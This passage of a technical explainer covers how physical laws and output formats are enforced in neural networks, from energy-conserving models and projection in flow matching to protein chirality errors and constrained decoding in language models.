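A network that computes forces as the gradient of a learned energy conserves that energy, which may differ from the true one. *Physics-enhanced Neural Networks in the Small Data Regime* (2021) notes that a Hamiltonian network can learn an energy that is off by a constant. This doesn't affect the motion, which depends only on differences in energy, but other errors do. Suppose the true energy of a mass on a spring is (x² + v²)/2 and the network learns (1.21x² + v²)/2. The learned energy stays exactly constant, but the predicted mass oscillates 10% too fast and is half a cycle ahead after the real mass has completed five cycles. If the predicted mass is released from rest, its true energy is 21% too high each time it passes the centre.

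Consistency tests cannot detect this error. Hänseroth and Dreßler also tested the Lennard-Jones potential, a simple formula based only on the distances between pairs of atoms. It scored 0.99 overall, higher than the best trained model's 0.95, although the test materials included carbon, whose directional bonds the formula cannot describe.

The guarantee extends beyond the training data. *EquiFiLM* (2026) simulated a material with a model that uses gradient forces, including at an electric charge outside the training range. At that charge, the total energy drifted by only 0.01 millielectronvolts per atom over 1.5 picoseconds, while the exchange between kinetic and potential energy was about 500 times larger. The small drift does not mean the forces were accurate there. Beucler and colleagues similarly warn that a network that closes its budgets may still predict poorly in a warmer climate.

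The conservation law must also hold for the system being modeled. A basic Hamiltonian network cannot learn that friction slows a real pendulum, because it is built to conserve energy.

### Steps and jumps

The proof of energy conservation assumes continuous motion, but a computer moves atoms in steps. Take a mass on a spring with energy (x² + v²)/2 and steps of Δt = 0.1. The simplest method computes the new position and velocity from the old ones:

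x ← x + Δt · v, v ← v − Δt · x

Each step multiplies the energy by 1 + Δt², or 1.01. One oscillation takes about 63 steps, so the energy nearly doubles per oscillation even though the force is exact.

If the program updates the velocity first and uses the new velocity to move the mass, the quantity x² + v² − 0.1xv stays exactly constant, which keeps the energy within 11% of its starting value however long the simulation runs. Molecular simulations use similar methods, which nearly conserve a slightly altered energy when the steps are small enough. These methods cannot stop the drift caused by direct forces, because those forces are not derived from an energy.

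The energy must also change smoothly. *Orb-v3* (2025) describes a model that computes gradient forces but includes only a limited number of neighbours for each atom. When one neighbour replaces another, the forces jump slightly and the total energy drifts. Of the four versions compared, only the one with gradient forces and no limit on neighbours conserves energy rigorously.

### Laws that fit into a layer

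With these precautions, a built-in law holds for every input, apart from rounding errors for budgets and symmetries and small time-stepping errors for energy. But a designer can build in a law only if it is already known as a formula in the network's inputs and outputs. The formula can be nonlinear, since Beucler and colleagues handle products and powers by treating them as new variables. In a video of a falling ball, however, the inputs and outputs are pixels, so the layer would first have to locate the ball.

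No comparable layer exists for truth. Language models already end with a kind of budget-closing layer, which rescales the network's scores so that the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1, but this holds whether the model gives the highest probability to the right year for a bridge's opening or a wrong one. In arithmetic, a layer can guarantee a correct answer by calculating 17 × 23 instead of predicting it, but no equation gives the year in which a bridge opened.

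## Correcting physical outputs while they are being generated

A correction applied during generation works with an already trained model, whereas a built-in law has to be part of the network before training starts. The correction can also change from one request to the next. For example, the same model of temperature fields might have to match different starting temperatures for different requests. The main tool is projection, which replaces an output with the nearest one that satisfies the constraint.

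### A projection by hand

Suppose the four cells of a closed tank contain 3, 1, 2 and 5 kilograms of water in a generated field, and the total must be 10. Utkarsh and colleagues compute projections with the formula

u − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹h(u)

Here u is the list of cell values, h(u) is the residual, and J is the rate at which the residual changes with each cell. The residual is 11 − 10 = 1. An extra kilogram in any cell raises the total by one kilogram, so J = (1, 1, 1, 1) and JJᵀ = 4. The formula subtracts 1/4 from each cell and returns (2.75, 0.75, 1.75, 4.75), which adds up to exactly 10. Taking the whole kilogram from the last cell would also bring the total to 10, but it would move the field twice as far.

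The same formula turns (0.1, 3, 3, 4.9) into (−0.15, 2.75, 2.75, 4.65). The total is now 10, as required, but the first cell has negative mass. Setting that cell to zero afterwards would raise the total to 10.15. The nearest field with the right total and no negative mass is (0, 2.7, 2.7, 4.6), and finding it requires a method that can handle inequalities. Physics-Constrained Flow Matching (PCFM), by Utkarsh and colleagues, handles only equations. More generally, a projection enforces only the constraints that someone has specified.

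### To the end of the flow and back

The simplest approach is to project the finished output once. PCFM also corrects the sample on the way, so that the network can adapt the rest of the field to the constraint. It does not project the noisy intermediate states themselves, because a half-finished field that is still mostly noise has no reason to add up to 10 kilograms. With time running from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished field), each step from t to a slightly later time t′ has four parts:

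1. **Shoot.** The program follows the network's velocity from the current state all the way to time 1, which gives a rough guess at the finished field.
2. **Project.** It applies the projection formula once to this guess.
3. **Return.** It mixes the projected guess with the original noise, as (1 − t′) · noise + t′ · projected guess.
4. **Correct.** It can then adjust this mixture slightly, so that the network's next guess will have a smaller residual.

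After the last step, the program repeats the projection formula until the residual is down to rounding error.

The third part uses the same straight path from noise to data as training did. It avoids running the network backwards, which can make small numerical errors grow quickly. At t′ = 0.2, the mixture on this path is still 80% noise.

The fourth part is optional, and Utkarsh and colleagues used it only for the heat equation, where it accounted for nearly all of PCFM's advantage over ECI, the earlier hard-constraint method. ECI's error in the mean solution was 0.0070. PCFM had an error of 0.0068 without the fourth part but with an added smoothness constraint, and 0.0024 with the fourth part. Without this part, PCFM is equivalent to ECI when the constraints are linear and do not overlap.

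### Results on four equations

For each equation, the researchers trained one flow-matching model on 5,000 to 10,000 solutions. They then fixed an initial state or a boundary value and compared the generated solutions with true solutions that had the same one. The mean error in the table is the squared difference between the average generated solution and the average true one. The violation is the average error in the conserved total, and it was zero for PCFM in every test.

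| Test | Mean error, PCFM | Mean error, ECI | Mean error, no enforcement | Violation, ECI | Violation, no enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, fixed start | 0.0024 | 0.0070 | 0.046 | 0 | 0.021 |
| Navier–Stokes (fluid flow), fixed start | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.165 | 0 | 0.186 |
| Reaction–diffusion, fixed start | 0.0003 | 0.0032 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.039 |
| Burgers, fixed boundary | 0.0034 | 0.0036 | 0.049 | 0.157 | 0.069 |
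| Burgers, fixed start | 0.0005 | 0.100 | 0.137 | 2.05 | 0.069 |

ECI conserves the total on the first two equations, where the law is linear, but not on the others. DiffusionPDE and D-Flow use soft constraints. DiffusionPDE had mean errors close to those of the unconstrained model in all five tests. D-Flow, which searches for starting noise that leads to a good output, did better but still violated the constraints. ECI reproduced the spread of the solutions more accurately than PCFM for reaction–diffusion and for Burgers' equation with a fixed boundary.

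The comparison with the unconstrained model overstates the advantage of all the other methods. The unconstrained model is not given the initial state used in the test, so it generates solutions for many different initial states, and their average is bound to differ from the right answer. PCFM's lower errors therefore come partly from the extra information in the constraint.

The Burgers tests also show how easily a constraint can be written down incorrectly. The appendix by Utkarsh and colleagues derives that the total changes at the rate ½u(0)² − ½u(1)², where u(0) and u(1) are the values at the two ends. If these are 1 and 0, the total grows by 0.5 per unit of time. Yet the constraint that the appendix lists for these tests keeps the total constant, and projection would enforce this wrong constraint just as exactly as the right one. The program seems to have used the right version, because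 the unconstrained model's violation was only 0.069 and genuine solutions would violate the listed version by much more.

### When the solver finds nothing

One application of the formula is enough for a linear constraint, but a nonlinear constraint needs several. For example, if a 2-kilogram ball must have a kinetic energy of 4 joules, its speed v must satisfy v² = 4. If the generated speed is 3, repeating the formula gives 2.167, then 2.006, then 2.00001, approaching the correct speed of 2.

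Utkarsh and colleagues prove that the final projection succeeds under three main conditions. The constraint has to be smooth, the rows of J must be independent of each other near the solutions, and the starting residual must be small enough. They report that the earlier steps typically bring the residual below 0.001. Each condition can fail:

- If the generated speed is 0, J is 0 as well, and the formula divides by zero.
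- If the constraint is u³ − 2u + 2 = 0 and the starting value is 0, the formula returns 1, then 0, then 1 again, and so on forever. A solution exists near −1.77, but the start is too far from it.
- If the developer fixes all four cells of the tank and also their total, the last condition is redundant. JJᵀ then has no inverse, even when the four values add up correctly. When they do not, no solution exists at all.

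This kind of failure is at least easy to detect. The program can compute the residual of the finished output and withhold the output if the residual is too large.

*MintFlow* (Park, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which PCFM increased the constraint violation. The task was to generate images of handwritten digits, and each image had to stay the same when a second network compressed and rebuilt it. The average violation was 0.0045 without correction and 0.102 after PCFM, more than 20 times as large.

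One likely reason is that such a network rarely rebuilds an image perfectly, so there may be no point that satisfies the constraint. The formula then has no solution to converge to. For example, no real number satisfies u² + 0.01 = 0, and one step of the formula moves u from 0.01 to −0.495. Replacing a physical equation with a learned measure of quality can therefore mean that the convergence proof no longer applies.

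### The cost in realism

Projection can make an output less realistic even when it satisfies the constraint, because the nearest feasible field may not occur in nature. Projecting at every step can reduce realism more than projecting once. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Flow Matching for High-Fidelity Constraint-Aware Generation*, show this with points on a plane. Each finished point must lie on one of two vertical lines, at x = −1 and x = 1, and the data distribution puts more probability on the right-hand line. Projecting the noisy point from the first step onward sends it to the closer line, so the noise largely determines which line it ends on before the network has had much influence. The error in the two lines' shares of the points was 0.231 with projection at every step, 0.152 with ECI and 0.080 with a single projection at the end. All three methods satisfied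 the constraint exactly.

In a second experiment by Liang and colleagues, the training videos showed an object moving only under the Earth's gravity, while the constraint required motion under the Moon's gravity. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value means a closer match.

| Method | Violation of the law of motion | FID |
|---|---|---|
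| No enforcement | 278 | 17.0 |
| Projection at every step | 0.83 | 27.2 |
| Chance-constrained flow matching | 0.01 | 26.8 |

The corrected videos obeyed the Moon's gravity but looked less real. After the program moved the object to the correct position, the network tended to pull it back towards the path it would have followed on Earth, which left faint ghosts in the background. The ghosts also interfered with the program that located the object, so some of the remaining violations may be measurement errors.

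PCFM is meant to avoid this problem by projecting a guess at the finished field, but researchers disagree about how well it works. On Navier–Stokes, Utkarsh and colleagues found that it cut the mean error from 0.165 to 0.046. Liang and colleagues, on their version of the test, found that it raised the error from 0.15 to 0.17, and Christopher and colleagues found an increase from 0.198 to 0.288. The last two papers share an author, and all three teams were promoting their own methods, so the differences may partly reflect how each team set up the competing methods. Liang and colleagues attribute the increase they found to the rough guess in the first part of each step. In a large field, this guess can be far off early on, and projecting it then mixes its errors back into the sample.

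### Loosening the constraint early on

Chance-constrained flow matching starts with a loose constraint and tightens it as the noise disappears. The state at time t is a mixture of noise and a finished field. If the noise were known, the program could subtract it and test the finished field directly, but after the first correction the state no longer lies on the path that began at the original noise. Liang and colleagues therefore treat the noise as random and require only that the constraint hold with a probability of at least α, which they set to ½tⁿ, where the developer chooses n.

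Because the noise follows a normal distribution, this requirement reduces to an ordinary limit with some slack. Take the four cells again, with the rule that the finished total may be at most 10, and n = 1. The program divides the current total by t to estimate the finished total. The estimate may then be as high as

10 − 2 · (1 − t)/t · Φ⁻¹(α)

where Φ⁻¹(α) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability α, and 2 is the length of J. At t = 0.1 the limit is 39.6, which hardly restricts anything. It falls to 11.35 at t = 0.5 and to 10.03 at t = 0.9. At t = 1 the slack is gone, so the last projection is an ordinary one with an ordinary guarantee.

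Tightening the constraint later reduced the error in the shares to 0.025 in the experiment with two lines. On Navier–Stokes the mean error was 0.08, about half that of PCFM, and the total was conserved to within rounding error. The gain on reaction–diffusion was small, 0.033 against 0.036. The method was also about 30% faster than PCFM, which took 28 times as long as the unconstrained model. In the Moon videos, its FID was barely better than that of projecting at every step. Later tightening helps when the network can still produce a realistic output that satisfies the constraint, but the network for the Moon videos was trained only on the Earth's gravity, so its training data contained no such outputs.

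### Training with the projection in place

Christopher and colleagues place the projection inside the training loss. The ordinary flow-matching loss compares the network's predicted field with the true one. Their loss projects the prediction first:

average of ‖P(predicted field) − true field‖²

where P is the projection. As noted earlier, the ordinary loss does not distinguish an error of (0.1, 0.1) in a two-cell field from one of (0.1, −0.1), although only the first changes the total. Projection removes the first error completely and leaves the second untouched, so the new losses are 0 and 0.02. The network can then concentrate on the errors that the projection will not repair. This differs from a physics penalty, which punishes the error that the projection would have removed anyway.

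With the same sampler as PCFM, the new training lowered the mean error on three of four tests. The error fell from 0.0024 to 0.0017 for reaction–diffusion, from 0.038 to 0.036 for Burgers' equation with a fixed start, and from 0.288 to 0.283 for Navier–Stokes. For Burgers' equation with a fixed boundary, the error rose from 0.0018 to 0.0026, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. On Navier–Stokes, the unconstrained model still had the lowest mean error.

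The benefit was clearer in the design of porous rock, where each generated image had to contain a given proportion of pores. Both methods met this target exactly, and the new training cut the error from 0.50 to 0.37. For wind fields, the new training cut the violation from 0.0046 to 0.0004 for a rule about how gusts at neighbouring points vary together. However, it reproduced the variance of the wind less accurately than PCFM. Christopher and colleagues suggest that the network may learn to avoid highly variable fields because they are harder to project.

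Training takes more computation because every step has to solve a projection, and the developer has to know the kind of constraint in advance. The constraint's values can still change after training, since the tests used initial states and boundary values that were not in the training data. Starting from an already trained model reduces the extra computation.

### One small push at the right moment

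MintFlow changes neither the network nor most of the path. It first generates a field without any constraint and measures its residual. It then finds the smallest change to an intermediate state that would have led the same network to a feasible result. Suppose the finished field contains 11 kilograms of water instead of 10, and the second half of the flow doubles any change in the total. Removing 0.5 kilograms halfway through should then give exactly 10. The network continues as usual from the corrected state and can rearrange the water into a realistic pattern.

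The program works backwards through the network to calculate how sensitive the result is to a change at each moment. It chooses when to apply a correction by weighing the correction's size against the length of the remaining path, since a long path can amplify the correction's effect. A correction near the end is almost the same as an ordinary projection.

The calculation treats the rest of the flow as linear, so the result usually misses the constraint slightly. Park and colleagues prove that the residual is at most a constant times the square of the push, so halving the push cuts this bound to a quarter. The program can repeat the procedure if the residual is still too large.

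The next table gives their results for two equations. The distance is between the generated fields and numerical solutions with the same initial states and physical constants.

| Method | Violation, heat | Distance, heat | Violation, reaction–diffusion | Distance, reaction–diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0.0052 | 0.049 | 1.9 | 0.021 |
| PCFM | 0.0000001 | 0.449 | 0.000008 | 0.165 |
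| MintFlow | 0.000004 | 0.015 | 0.0003 | 0.019 |

PCFM satisfied the constraints best, but its outputs were about eight or nine times as far from the true solutions as those of the model without enforcement. Park and colleagues also simulated what should have followed from the initial state of each generated field. For the heat equation, the PCFM fields differed from these simulations by 0.445 on average, and the MintFlow fields by 0.012.

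These figures seem to contradict the original results for PCFM, but the two tests set the initial state differently. Utkarsh and colleagues required the same initial state for every sample, which the unconstrained model could match only by luck. Park and colleagues took each sample's required initial state from the unconstrained model's own output, so that output was nearly right before any correction. For the heat equation, projecting it once would have changed it very little, so the large distance for PCFM must come from the method's repeated returns along the straight path or from how Park and colleagues set it up.

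Park and colleagues found the same pattern in small colour photographs that had to have a prescribed colour tone. PCFM met the target to 12 decimal places, but its FID was 125, compared with 11 for the unconstrained images. MintFlow missed the target by 0.00002 and had an FID of 5. Park and colleagues accept that ECI and PCFM remain preferable when only the residual matters. For most uses, a violation of 0.00002 is harmless, so a recognizable picture matters more. The smaller residual could matter more in, for example, a climate simulation that repeats its calculation millions of times.

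### Proteins with the wrong handedness

Molecular structures have constraints that are harder to write as equations. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that predicts how proteins, DNA and other molecules fit together, using a diffusion model to generate the position of every atom. AlphaFold 3 does not need the carefully tuned training penalties that AlphaFold 2 used against impossible bond geometry. At low noise levels, the diffusion model has to place each atom precisely among its neighbours, which is usually enough to teach it normal bond lengths and angles.

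It is not always enough for chirality, the difference between a molecule and its mirror image. The two have identical bond lengths and angles, so checking those cannot distinguish them. A program can distinguish them by computing a signed volume. If three neighbours of an atom lie at positions a, b and c relative to it, the number (a × b) · c is positive for one arrangement and negative for its mirror image. AlphaFold 3 violated chirality at a rate of 4.4%. It can also place atoms of a protein slightly too close to those of a ligand, a small molecule that binds to the protein.

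Abramson and colleagues deal with both errors by generating several structures from different random starts and selecting among them. In most of their tests, the program generated 25 structures and kept the one with the highest confidence score. This helps only if at least one structure is correct and scores highest.

The rate may also vary widely between molecules around the 4.4% average. *Physical Implausibility of Carbohydrate Ligands in Results of Deep Learning-Based Cofolding Methods* notes that the AlphaFold 3 paper did not break the rate down by ligand type, and that carbohydrates contain unusually many chiral atoms. If each chiral atom had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a molecule with one such atom would be wrong 1% of the time, and a sugar chain with 20 of them 18% of the time.

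Boltz-1x, a version of the open structure-prediction model Boltz, steers the atoms during generation using potentials, artificial energies that rise when a structure breaks a rule. For a carbon and an oxygen atom that must stay at least 2.47 ångströms apart, the potential could be (2.47 − d)² when their distance d is smaller than that, and zero otherwise. Its slope pushes the two atoms apart. Another potential can push a signed volume towards the correct sign. These are soft constraints, because the network's next step can undo the push, and a structure that violates several rules at once may get stuck between them.

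Liang and colleagues also tried chance constraints on docking, the task of placing a ligand in a protein. They compared their method with FlexDock, which learns from penalties and rejects bad samples. In the table, a structure is valid if it passes a standard set of checks on bonds, angles and clashes, and accurate if the ligand is within 2 ångströms of its true position.

| Structures drawn, steps each | Method | Valid | Accurate | Both |
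|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Chance-constrained | 47.7% | 32.2% | 22.0% |
| 1, 2 | FlexDock | 20.3% | 31.4% | 9.3% |
| 1, 10 | Chance-constrained | 78.8% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| 1, 10 | FlexDock | 57.9% | 31.6% | 24.3% |
| 10, 10 | Chance-constrained | 85.0% | 37.9% | 35.9% |
| 10, 10 | FlexDock | 80.5% | 38.1% | 35.3% |

Enforcing the constraints more than doubled the share of valid structures when computing time was short, but it hardly changed the share of accurate ones. With ten structures and ten steps, the two methods were almost equal on the combined measure. Even in the best result, well under 100% of the structures were valid, because the program enforced simplified versions of the constraints to save time.

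### Physically possible, but would it bind?

A predicted ligand can have correct bonds and no clashes with other atoms, yet sit in a pocket that would repel it. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters and colleagues looked for such cases in co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3 and Boltz, which predict the structure of a protein and its ligand together. They changed the amino acids that line the binding pocket, or chemical groups on the ligand, so that electric charges or a lack of space should have driven the ligand out.

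In both kinds of test, the models tended to preserve the original arrangement. They often left the ligand where it was, though in some tests it moved part of the way, so they responded somewhat to the changes. Kang and colleagues saw similar behavior in video models, which copied the most similar training example when physical law required a different outcome. Steering would not have corrected the error without an added potential for electric attraction and repulsion. A full account of binding would also need to include the surrounding water and compare the ligand's energy inside and outside the pocket.

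A model that fails such a test can still help find drugs. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* notes that AlphaFold 2 structures gave poor results when researchers used them to reproduce known ligand positions, but led to about as many hits, of similar quality, as experimental structures did in searches for new ligands. A search can still succeed despite many wrong predictions because a laboratory tests the candidates afterwards, but someone who relies on a single predicted structure does not have that check.

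### Exact for the written equations

If the final projection converges, the output satisfies every equation in the specification up to rounding error, regardless of the starting noise or the quality of the network. This holds for PCFM, and for chance-constrained flow matching if it ends with an exact projection. Convergence is certain for linear constraints that do not contradict or repeat each other. A developer usually cannot guarantee convergence in advance for nonlinear constraints, but can promise to release only outputs whose residual is below a stated limit. MintFlow and steering need the same final check because neither guarantees a residual of zero.

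The guarantee depends on having a distance to minimize and a slope to follow, and a false sentence has neither. The years 1923 and 1932 are close together, but nothing in the sentence "The bridge opened in 1923" shows whether the date should be earlier or later, or by how much. Programs that enforce rules on text during generation therefore block forbidden tokens instead of adjusting a finished draft.

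## Restricting the words a language model may choose

Researchers call this blocking of tokens constrained decoding. Developers mostly use it for output that other programs must read. For example, a program that collects facts about bridges can process {"year": 1932}, written in the common data format JSON, but not the sentence "It opened in 1932, I think".

While the language model writes, a second program tracks the text so far and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, Z, so that they add up to 1. This step is called masking. Suppose the output must be a four-digit year, and the model gives 60% to "It", 30% to "1932" and 10% to "1936". The program blocks "It", so Z is 0.4, and the two years rise to 75% and 25%.

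For simple formats, the tracking program is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. A four-digit year needs five states, one for each number of digits written so far, from zero to four. The token "19" leads from state 0 to state 2, where "32" is allowed but "325" is not. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) works out in advance which tokens each state allows, so the program only has to look them up during generation.

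A finite automaton cannot keep track of brackets nested to arbitrary depth, so JSON and programming languages need a parser that also records the brackets still open. *GRID* (2026) points out that the obvious way to compute the mask is very slow, because it parses the whole text again for every candidate token at every step.

### Valid if it finishes

The tracking program lets the model end the text only when the text is valid. Every finished output therefore has the right form, regardless of the request or the quality of the model, provided the program implements the format correctly.

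However, the output may be cut off before it is complete, because JSON sets no maximum length for a text field and a model can keep writing one until it reaches its token limit. A developer can prevent this by choosing a format whose longest valid output fits within the limit.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the content is correct, since {"year": 1923} is as valid as {"year": 1932}. Masking can force a model to guess. If a model would answer "I don't know" 60% of the time but the field accepts only four digits, the model has to name a year every time. A format for factual answers should therefore include an option such as "unknown".

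### How masking distorts the probabilities

The simplest way to get valid texts from a language model is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards the invalid results. Suppose a model starts 90% of its texts with A and 10% with B, and that 1% of the texts starting with A are valid and all of those starting with B are valid. Out of 1,000 texts, 9 that start with A and 100 that start with B remain, so A starts 8% of the valid texts. This is correct conditioning, because it leaves the relative probabilities of the valid texts unchanged. But it discards 891 of the 1,000 texts, and a stricter format could rule out nearly all of them.

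Masking doesn't discard any generated texts, but it allows both openings because each can lead to a valid text. The model still opens with A 90% of the time, and the mask then forces it into one of the rare valid continuations.

| Opening | Model alone | Valid continuations | Correct conditioning | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 8% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 100% | 92% | 10% |

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, show the effect in a real model. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. When they used masking to impose a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because whenever the model began with 0, it had to continue to 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates the distortion for a model that gives all 17 valid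 strings equal probability. The string 00000 should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives it 1/2.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, masking never lowers the probability of a correct answer that the format allows, which seems to contradict the preceding claim. The result holds because each step divides the answer's probability by the total probability of the allowed tokens, which is at most 1.

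Both results are right. Suppose that in the example with A and B, each opening has just one valid continuation and the correct answer starts with B. Masking leaves the correct answer's probability at 10%, as the theorem permits, although correct conditioning would raise it to 92%. The probability of the wrong answer that starts with A rises from 0.9% to 90%. Without the mask, most outputs would have been visibly invalid and a program could have rejected them, but the mask turns them into valid wrong answers.

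### Correcting the distortion

An exact correction would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without restrictions after that token, would produce a valid text. For A this gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and for B 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which are again 8% and 92% of the total. Masking in effect treats every chance above zero as 1. Computing the chance exactly is infeasible for a real network because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

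Park and colleagues estimate the probability that a given opening will lead to a valid text, using repeated samples and an algorithm called ASAp. The first sample uses ordinary masking, and the program records how much probability the mask removes at each step. If the first sample opens with A and the mask removes 99% of the probability at the next token, the program lowers its estimate for A from 1 to 0.01. The second sample then opens with A only 8% of the time. When the invalid continuations are spread over many branches, the program needs many samples to find them. With more samples, the estimates converge to the true values, provided the model always ends its texts eventually.

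ASAp converged slowly in practice. On some of the 36 problems tested, its distribution had hardly improved after 2,000 samples. It found correct solutions 38% more often than masking on formulas for binary numbers, but 73% less often on programs that edit text. Results varied even more between single problems, with 1,588 of ASAp's 2,000 samples correct on one, compared with 12 for masking, and only 69 correct on another, compared with 363 for masking. Restoring the model's own distribution helps only if the correct answer is likely under that distribution.

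Sequential Monte Carlo reaches a similar goal by writing several texts in parallel. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied it to language models, and Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed it further. Their program repeats three steps:

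1. **Extend.** It adds one token to each text, using an ordinary mask.
2. **Reweight.** It multiplies each text's weight by Z, the total probability of the tokens that the mask allowed.
3. **Resample.** It draws a new set of texts from the old one in proportion to the weights, so promising texts get copied and the others tend to disappear.

If nine of ten texts open with A and one with B, and the mask then removes 99% of the probability after A, each A text has a weight of 0.01 and the B text a weight of 1. The A texts together have 0.09 of the total weight of 1.09, which is the correct 8%. But a sample of ten has a 35% chance of containing no text that opens with B, and reweighting cannot add one. The method is exact only in the limit of infinitely many texts.

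The reweighting step can also include checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as simulating a plan. The next table gives results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, generating ten texts in parallel. The scores for database queries and planning goals are the share of correct answers. The score for molecules measures how closely they resemble drugs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Database queries | Planning goals | Molecules |
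|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.531 | 0.063 | 0.132 |
| Masking | 0.559 | 0.086 | 0.189 |
| Masking, with weights applied at the end | 0.597 | 0.083 | 0.228 |
| Full method with slow checks | 0.620 | 0.419 | 0.577 |

Correcting the distortion modestly improved results on two of the three tasks. On planning goals and molecules, most of the improvement came with the slow checks and the resampling. These checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but the model also had to write ten texts instead of one.

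Other repairs trade accuracy against computing resources in different ways. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from a complete valid text and repeatedly rewrites part of it. Princis et al. (2025), in *TreeCoder*, note that this can converge quickly on structured tasks, whereas sequential Monte Carlo runs well in parallel but needs more memory. After an invalid token, masking returns to the previous token and ASAp returns to the beginning, while *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) returns to a randomly chosen point in between. *GrammarRL* (2026) moves the extra computation to training by fine-tuning the model for the grammar. It reports an average gain of 9.8 points over masking, with no extra computation during generation.

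### Does a required format harm reasoning?

Many developers worry that a model reasons worse when it has to write in a fixed format. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported a significant decline in performance on three reasoning tasks, with stricter formats generally causing larger declines. But on classification tasks the strictest setting often helped, probably because it ruled out answers that were not on the list.

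Part of the decline came from the order of the output fields. In the study's task of giving the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field. A language model cannot use reasoning it has not yet written, so GPT-3.5 answered without any.

In November 2024, Kurt disputed the conclusion in *Say What You Mean*, written on behalf of .txt, a company that makes constrained-decoding software. The study used different prompts for free and formatted answers, and one of the JSON prompts told the model to use a tool without naming it or mentioning JSON. The study also used a second language model to extract the answers. On one set of recorded answers, the measured accuracy was 35% with a strict text search, 57% with the second model and 61% with a more forgiving search.

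When Kurt repeated the three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, the formatted answers scored slightly higher on all of them: 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%. The company has an interest in this result. The differences are also small, with the four-point gap on the last-letter task amounting to six of 150 questions. The rerun is good evidence that masking did no serious harm in these tests, but weak evidence that it helped.

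Castillo, in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, then confirmed the result for Llama but not for GPT-4o-mini. On a task about tracking objects as people swap them, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.1% in free text and 89.8% with an enforced JSON format. When the prompt included three worked examples, the scores were 92.7% and 65.9%. Both the prompt and the mask differ in these comparisons, so they do not show which causes the loss.

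In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it by masking. Across six open-weight models, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. The table shows averages over mathematics, science and logic problems. For Claude and Grok, the last column covers only JSON.

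| Model | Free text | Change when asked for a format | Change when masking enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |

Newer closed models lost little or nothing, except for GPT-5.4 nano, which did well with enforced JSON but scored 59.4 points lower in mathematics with enforced XML. Lee and colleagues treat this as a fault of that model, but it is still a reason for developers to test the exact combination of model and format they plan to use.

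Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, found that masking matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and expected format stayed the same. On the last-letter task, it raised the scores of six models by 2.8 to 5.8 points. In that comparison, the models had finished reasoning before masking began, so it could not have disturbed their reasoning. The two groups also score answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues mark a correct answer in a broken format as wrong, so masking can raise the score just by repairing the format. Lee and colleagues try to recover such answers, so repairing the format raises their scores less. The stricter count is more relevant to developers whose software cannot read badly formatted answers.

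The papers largely agree that the remedy is to let the model reason freely and apply the format only to the final answer. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that accuracy on mathematical problems recovered whenever free reasoning came first. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy the same way.

### Allowing only claims found in a database

A mask could also block false claims if a program could look up the true ones. For example, if a database lists the year each bridge opened, the program could allow only "1932" after the model has written "The bridge opened in". If the database has no entry for the bridge, no token is allowed, and the program has to go back or abstain. This method amounts to enforcing Bouyamourn's evidential closure one token at a time. The program must recognize from an unfinished sentence which fact is coming next, which is easy for a fixed template and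 very hard for ordinary prose.

*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) proposes a system that checks a model's complete answer against a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form (subject, relation, object). The model receives relevant entries from the graph and writes an answer, then another program extracts the claims. If any claim is missing from the graph, or breaks a rule such as "a river's source is higher than its mouth", the system replaces the whole answer with "I don't know". Ackermann and Emanuilov describe the system as part of the generation process, but their published algorithm masks no tokens.

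The system correctly answered 89.1% of questions about rivers in the United States. It gave no false answers to questions that the graph could not answer, and it abstained only when appropriate. The results for 595 questions about philosophers were almost the same. A system that only retrieved relevant documents was just as accurate, at 89.5%, but could not abstain when the documents were insufficient.

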